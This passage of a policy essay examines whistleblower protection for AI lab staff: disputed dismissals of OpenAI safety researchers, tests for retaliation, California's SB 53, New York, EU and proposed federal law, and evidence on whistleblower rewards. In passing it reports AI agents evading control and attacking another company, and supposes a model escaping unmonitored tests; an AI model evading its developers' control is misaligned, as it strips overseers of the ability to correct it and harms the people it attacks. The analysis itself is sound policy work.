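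The rules also need to specify which subjects staff may discuss. For example, staff could always tell an evaluator whether the monitors were running, what had gone wrong and whether a new design made a model harder to monitor, but could never share passwords, weights or enough detail to copy the design. A named person would answer questions about anything in between, in writing, within two working days. If that person approved something by mistake, the employee who relied on the approval would not be at fault. Under such rules, Balesni would have had a written approval to point to, or OpenAI could have shown that he never got one.

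Someone who promptly reports an accidental breach should have the kind of limited immunity that pilots get when they report to NASA. It would cover honest mistakes but not deliberate leaks. If Wang's account is right, it would have covered her.

Before a dismissal, the employee should receive written reasons that identify the rule, the act, the date and the evidence. A reviewer from outside the employee's management chain should then hear both sides. The reviewer needs permission to see the secrets involved, or the company could win any case by saying the evidence is too sensitive. The reviewer should also decide what investigators may read on a personal phone, because it might contain messages to a lawyer or a regulator.

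A company that suspects an employee of spying can cut off the person's access immediately and keep paying them while a panel reviews the case. If each of the three earned $1 million a year, two weeks' pay for all of them would be about $115,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The review would give OpenAI a much better answer to the charge of retaliation.

### How to tell retaliation from discipline

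A company disciplines an employee for breaking a rule and retaliates against one for raising a concern. Managers can do both at once by enforcing a widely ignored rule only against a critic, so a dismissal can be retaliatory even if the employee broke a rule. A more useful test is whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never raised a concern.

The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people. Its investigators interviewed others besides the three, and some of them may also have used Signal with outsiders. Suppose ten employees had done so in similar ways, three of them were known critics, and the company dismissed only those three. If it had chosen three at random, the chance of picking those three would be 1 in 120. But a fair comparison has to account for how much more safety researchers talk to outsiders than most engineers do, which gives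 them more chances to break the rules by accident or leak something important.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though all three meetings took place at the same time. The different reasons could mean that OpenAI decided to remove the three as a group and then looked for grounds, but one leak inquiry could also uncover different violations by different people. The simultaneous meetings are weaker evidence, because a company worried about leaks would not want the first person it dismissed to warn the others.

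OpenAI has not said publicly who decided on the dismissals, though Korbak says its head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. If people he had argued with about METR's access made the decision, an independent review would have been especially important.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The inquiry followed a real leak, and Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement, so employees did not generally lose their jobs for expressing concern publicly. This is weak evidence, though, because the company also endorsed the statement. The public record does not settle whether OpenAI retaliated. By the researchers' accounts, OpenAI put nothing in writing, which is a poor way to dismiss anyone, whether or not it was retaliation.

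### Why colleagues may go quiet either way

The chilling effect depends on what other employees believe, and most of them cannot see the evidence. They know that three colleagues worked closely with outside safety groups and lost their jobs, and that OpenAI won't say exactly why. They would know the same things even if the dismissals were completely justified.

Even a small doubt about whether the company would treat her fairly can keep an employee silent. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that she will lose a job and equity worth $2 million if she speaks frankly with METR. Her expected loss is $10,000, and she gains nothing personally from the conversation, so she may not have it.

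Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he has a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey. The dismissed researchers may have added to the fear. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang telling staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups that "you could be next". Staff need that warning if she is right, but otherwise it could discourage people who were never in danger.

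OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing the three cases in public. It could publish its rules for talking to evaluators, state which conversations can never be grounds for dismissal, and let an independent reviewer check whether the investigation followed the rules in force in September. Engineers would then have to rely less on rumours about why their colleagues were dismissed.

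## What the law protects

A company can rewrite its rules for staff at any time, and an employee who relied on the old ones may have no way to enforce them. The claims she can bring in court depend mostly on the law where she works.

Most American lab staff work at will, so they can challenge a dismissal only if a law forbids the reason for it. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44 states make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. But courts have required the employee to identify a specific law that the employer broke.

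Much of what is dangerous at an AI lab is legal. For example, no federal statute specifies how closely a company must watch a model during tests. Congress has protected workers who raise safety concerns one industry at a time, and AI workers have no equivalent protection. Workers in aviation, nuclear power, food and mining have their own federal protections, and Bullock and Arnold point out that railway workers can report hazardous conditions even when no law has been broken.

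### The securities rule and the 2024 complaint

Some AI staff have therefore turned to laws written to protect investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a manager or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can pay them a reward.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards.

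OpenAI employees made a similar complaint in July 2024. They alleged that the company's agreements contained onerous non-disparagement clauses, made staff waive whistleblower rewards, and required them to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson and colleagues described the complaint as unresolved in June 2025.

Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have secured only the right to talk to the SEC about securities. To connect this with safety, the complaint argued that a company misleads investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. That may be right, but by the same logic, staff at a lab that made no such commitments would have the least protection, because the lab would not have misled investors.

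### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A few duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

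The special protections apply only to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour clearly qualifies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have qualified. The definition does not mention contractors.

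A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
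- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This is a high threshold. OpenAI's agents evaded control and attacked another company in July, but nobody has reported deaths or damage close to $1 billion. If an employee had warned in June of exactly what later happened, her warning might not have met the definition unless she also had reason to fear something much worse.

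Other serious concerns are further from SB 53's threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns played no part. She denies discriminating against anyone. Either way, the danger she described does not look like a catastrophic risk under the law.

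The act also protects reports that the act itself has been violated, which may prove more useful. A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a company promises in its framework to monitor certain tests and doesn't, it has broken the law, and an employee who reports this no longer has to show that 50 people might die. California's general whistleblower law then also protects colleagues who report the violation, whatever their jobs. But a company can narrow this protection by promising less in its framework.

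SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, says the act bans agreements that stop staff from speaking publicly. The actual ban is narrower, because the listed recipients do not include journalists or the public.

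Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Anyone who uses it in good faith must receive monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, but none of them sees a report that accuses them. This improves on OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for safety concerns. However, the act doesn't set a deadline for ending investigations or provide an appeal.

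An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons if she had not made the report. The act therefore puts most of the burden of proof on the company, which holds the records.

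A judge can also grant a temporary order before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other staff, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee might therefore keep her job while the case goes on. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but according to Bloomberg Government, the act, unlike other Californian whistleblower laws, does not expressly authorize compensation for lost earnings or distress.

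### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, appears to contain no staff protections. The state's general whistleblower law provides much of the missing protection because, as Wilson and colleagues note, it covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety as well as illegal acts. It applies to reports to a supervisor or a public body, but an employee normally has to try to tell her employer before going to the authorities.

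A lab employee in New York is in some ways better protected than one in San Francisco. She does not have to work in safety or report a danger that could kill more than 50 people to be protected, and New York's law also covers former employees and individual contractors. Illinois has had a broadly similar general whistleblower law since 2025. It is unclear whether SB 315, the state's frontier safety law, gives staff any further protection.

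### The European Union

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. This extension took effect on 2 August 2026.

A guide by Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, explains how the directive works. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, suppliers and former staff, provided EU law governs the working relationship. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can instead go straight to a national authority, which also has three months to respond, or six in complicated cases. If the employer then harms the person who reported, it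 has to prove that the report was not the reason.

The directive is also the only one of these laws that clearly allows a person to go public. She can do so if an earlier report brought no adequate response in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or if she has good reason to think the authority would expose her to retaliation or is colluding with the company.

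She is protected only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so poor monitoring might count as a breach. But Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether a risk that comes only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. The Act also excludes models made and used solely for scientific research, an exclusion that remains in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This should not help a company that plans to sell the model, though the company could still argue that the exclusion covers work done before the sale.

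How much staff can rely on the new protection also depends on where they work, because a directive takes effect through national laws. The European Commission reported in 2024 that several countries had not implemented this one properly. Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their laws.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has its own online reporting tool. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* reports that the tool accepts any official EU language and lets whistleblowers answer follow-up questions anonymously. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that the office opened it before the legal protection began, which left early users exposed to retaliation. The legal protection has since begun, but Koivula and Koch still expected reports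 to a national authority to be the most strongly protected.

The directive does not apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect employees, contractors and former staff nationwide, whether or not their company is a frontier developer.

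The U.S. Senate bill would cover staff who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

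The bill allows up to six years to file a court case, but it borrows the Labor Department procedure from aviation law, which gives people only 90 days to complain. Unless Congress clarifies this, a whistleblower who relied on the six-year limit could miss the deadline for the complaint, which is the first step.

AIWI supports the bill but wants changes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the words "appropriately respond", which have no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show that the danger was real and that the company had handled it badly, while the company could point to almost any response in its defence. The objection seems right, and the words seem easy to remove, because federal employees already have a version of this protection without them.

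Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that several unrelated bills failed this way before the election break. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

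If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The House's FRONTIER Act could also affect California's protections for staff, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The act would bring state frontier safety laws under federal control, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of the act's authors is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

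### One researcher, four conversations

Suppose a safety researcher at a large lab learns that colleagues are testing a new model's hacking ability while nobody monitors its reasoning. The company never promised to monitor these tests, so it has broken no law. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the model will escape and do enormous damage.

She tells her manager first. In California she is a covered employee under SB 53, but if she writes only that the monitoring is sloppy, the company can argue that she never reported a catastrophic risk. Her case would be stronger if she explained how the model could escape, what it could attack and why the damage could exceed $1 billion. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a 5% chance is a "material" risk, because the act gives no figure. SB 53 would probably not protect a colleague who trains models and sends the same message.

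If an employee raises a concern about tests at her lab and her manager does nothing, she may go to a regulator. A California act protects her if she writes to the attorney general. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of AI incidents under the same act, but the act does not list that office as a protected recipient. If she worked in Paris, the EU whistleblower directive would protect her in going to a French authority, as long as she reasonably suspected a breach of the AI Act. It would not protect her if she knew that the tests were lawful.

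Next she talks to an outside evaluator such as METR. This might be the quickest way to get an expert opinion, but none of the laws in the table below generally protects it. METR is not her manager or a public authority, and a private conversation with its staff is not a public disclosure. Her case would be stronger if her company had appointed the evaluator to receive internal reports, but she should get that in writing.

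Gitau and colleagues point out that someone who tests a lab's model for an independent organization is not the lab's employee or contractor, so the federal bill would probably not protect her from the lab. They want the bill to cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

Finally she calls a journalist. In the United States, none of these statutes protects that call. Her earlier reports are still protected, but the company can say it dismissed her for the leak, and it might be able to prove that it would have done so even if she had never made those reports. In Paris she would still be protected if she had reported first and received no adequate response within three months, or if the danger was imminent.

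| Whom she tells | Federal law today | California | New York | EU | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Only about securities fraud or similar crimes, at a listed company | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company is mishandling a serious danger |
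| Regulator | SEC, about possible securities violations | Attorney general or a federal authority, on the same condition | Public body, normally after trying to tell the employer | National authority, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition, and Congress too |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | No | Not in general | No |
| Journalist | No | No | No | After an inadequate response, or in an emergency | No |

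### Trade secrets and bad reports

Companies worry that whistleblower laws will help staff give away trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that a researcher can often report the result of a safety test without revealing how a model works, and that known cases of whistleblowers exposing trade secrets are rare. When she does need to reveal a secret, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already gives her immunity if she tells an official or a lawyer in confidence.

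But that immunity covers reports of suspected violations of law, so it may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Sometimes the danger is itself the secret, as with an architecture that makes models harder to monitor. Telling a regulator is a reasonable compromise, as long as the regulator can keep the secret. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on.

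Mistaken reports are a smaller problem than they seem. All these laws protect people who report a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong, as they must if most justified alarms are false. A false report made to an official in confidence also does much less damage than one published in a newspaper, which is the best argument for leaving journalists off the list of protected recipients.

Self-serving reports are harder to deal with. An employee who expects to lose her job could report a danger to make the company hesitate to dismiss her. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. If a lab dismisses 5% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons, it would dismiss about 1.2% in any 90 days, so among 100 people who made honest reports, the presumption would wrongly count against the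 company about once. More employees would make self-serving reports if doing so protected their jobs, but a company with good records should be able to show why it dismissed someone.

### Remedies that arrive too late

Legal cases take much longer than the decisions that staff are trying to influence. John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing, waited nearly four years for the Labor Department's safety agency to finish investigating his retaliation complaint. Three more years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath, and he died before the case ended. The 180-day limit in the federal bill would let an employee go to federal court instead of continuing to wait for the agency, though a court case can take years too.

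The money may also fall short of what a whistleblower loses. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and loses her job for two years, during which $2 million of equity would have vested. She has lost $3 million. If she won under the federal bill, she would get twice her lost salary, or $2 million, but Gitau and colleagues warn that courts disagree about whether to count unvested equity. If the court left it out and she had a one in three chance of winning, her expected payment would be about $670,000. Reinstatement might not help much if her old team no longer trusted her.

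Temporary orders like those in SB 53 are valuable because a judge can grant one while the employee still has a career to protect. The federal bill does not expressly provide for them. However, a temporary order for an employee would not stop the tests she was worried about, because that would take someone with power over the company.

### Whether protection and rewards change what people do

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%, although looking for fraud is part of their job. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each.

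Of the employees who raised alarms and whose names became known, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In a study by three economists, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The economists found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits. Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

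Rewards may also deter fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) that the SEC's programme made fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the companies it affected most. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. The average per whistleblower is about $5 million, although a few very large awards account for much of the total.

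Laws that protect whistleblowers without rewarding them have a weaker record. Sarbanes-Oxley has a burden of proof much like SB 53's, but the law professor Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage during its first three years. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary that was not itself listed, a problem Congress corrected in 2010. Some of the other cases were probably weak, and the figures don't count any retaliation the law deterred, but they show how much can depend on a definition like "covered employee".

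The SEC's whistleblower rewards would be difficult to copy for AI safety. The agency pays 10% to 30% of what it collects, but a danger that breaks no law produces no fine to share. Even when a large developer violates SB 53's safety rules, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A 30% share of that would be $300,000, far less than the $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. The federal bill offers no rewards, though Legal 500 notes that the False Claims Act could apply if an AI company defrauded the government.

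All this evidence is about fraud, which is illegal and usually leaves financial records. An AI researcher who raises an alarm more often has to persuade people that something might happen. Better evidence may come from California, where the attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of covered employees' reports every year from January 2027.
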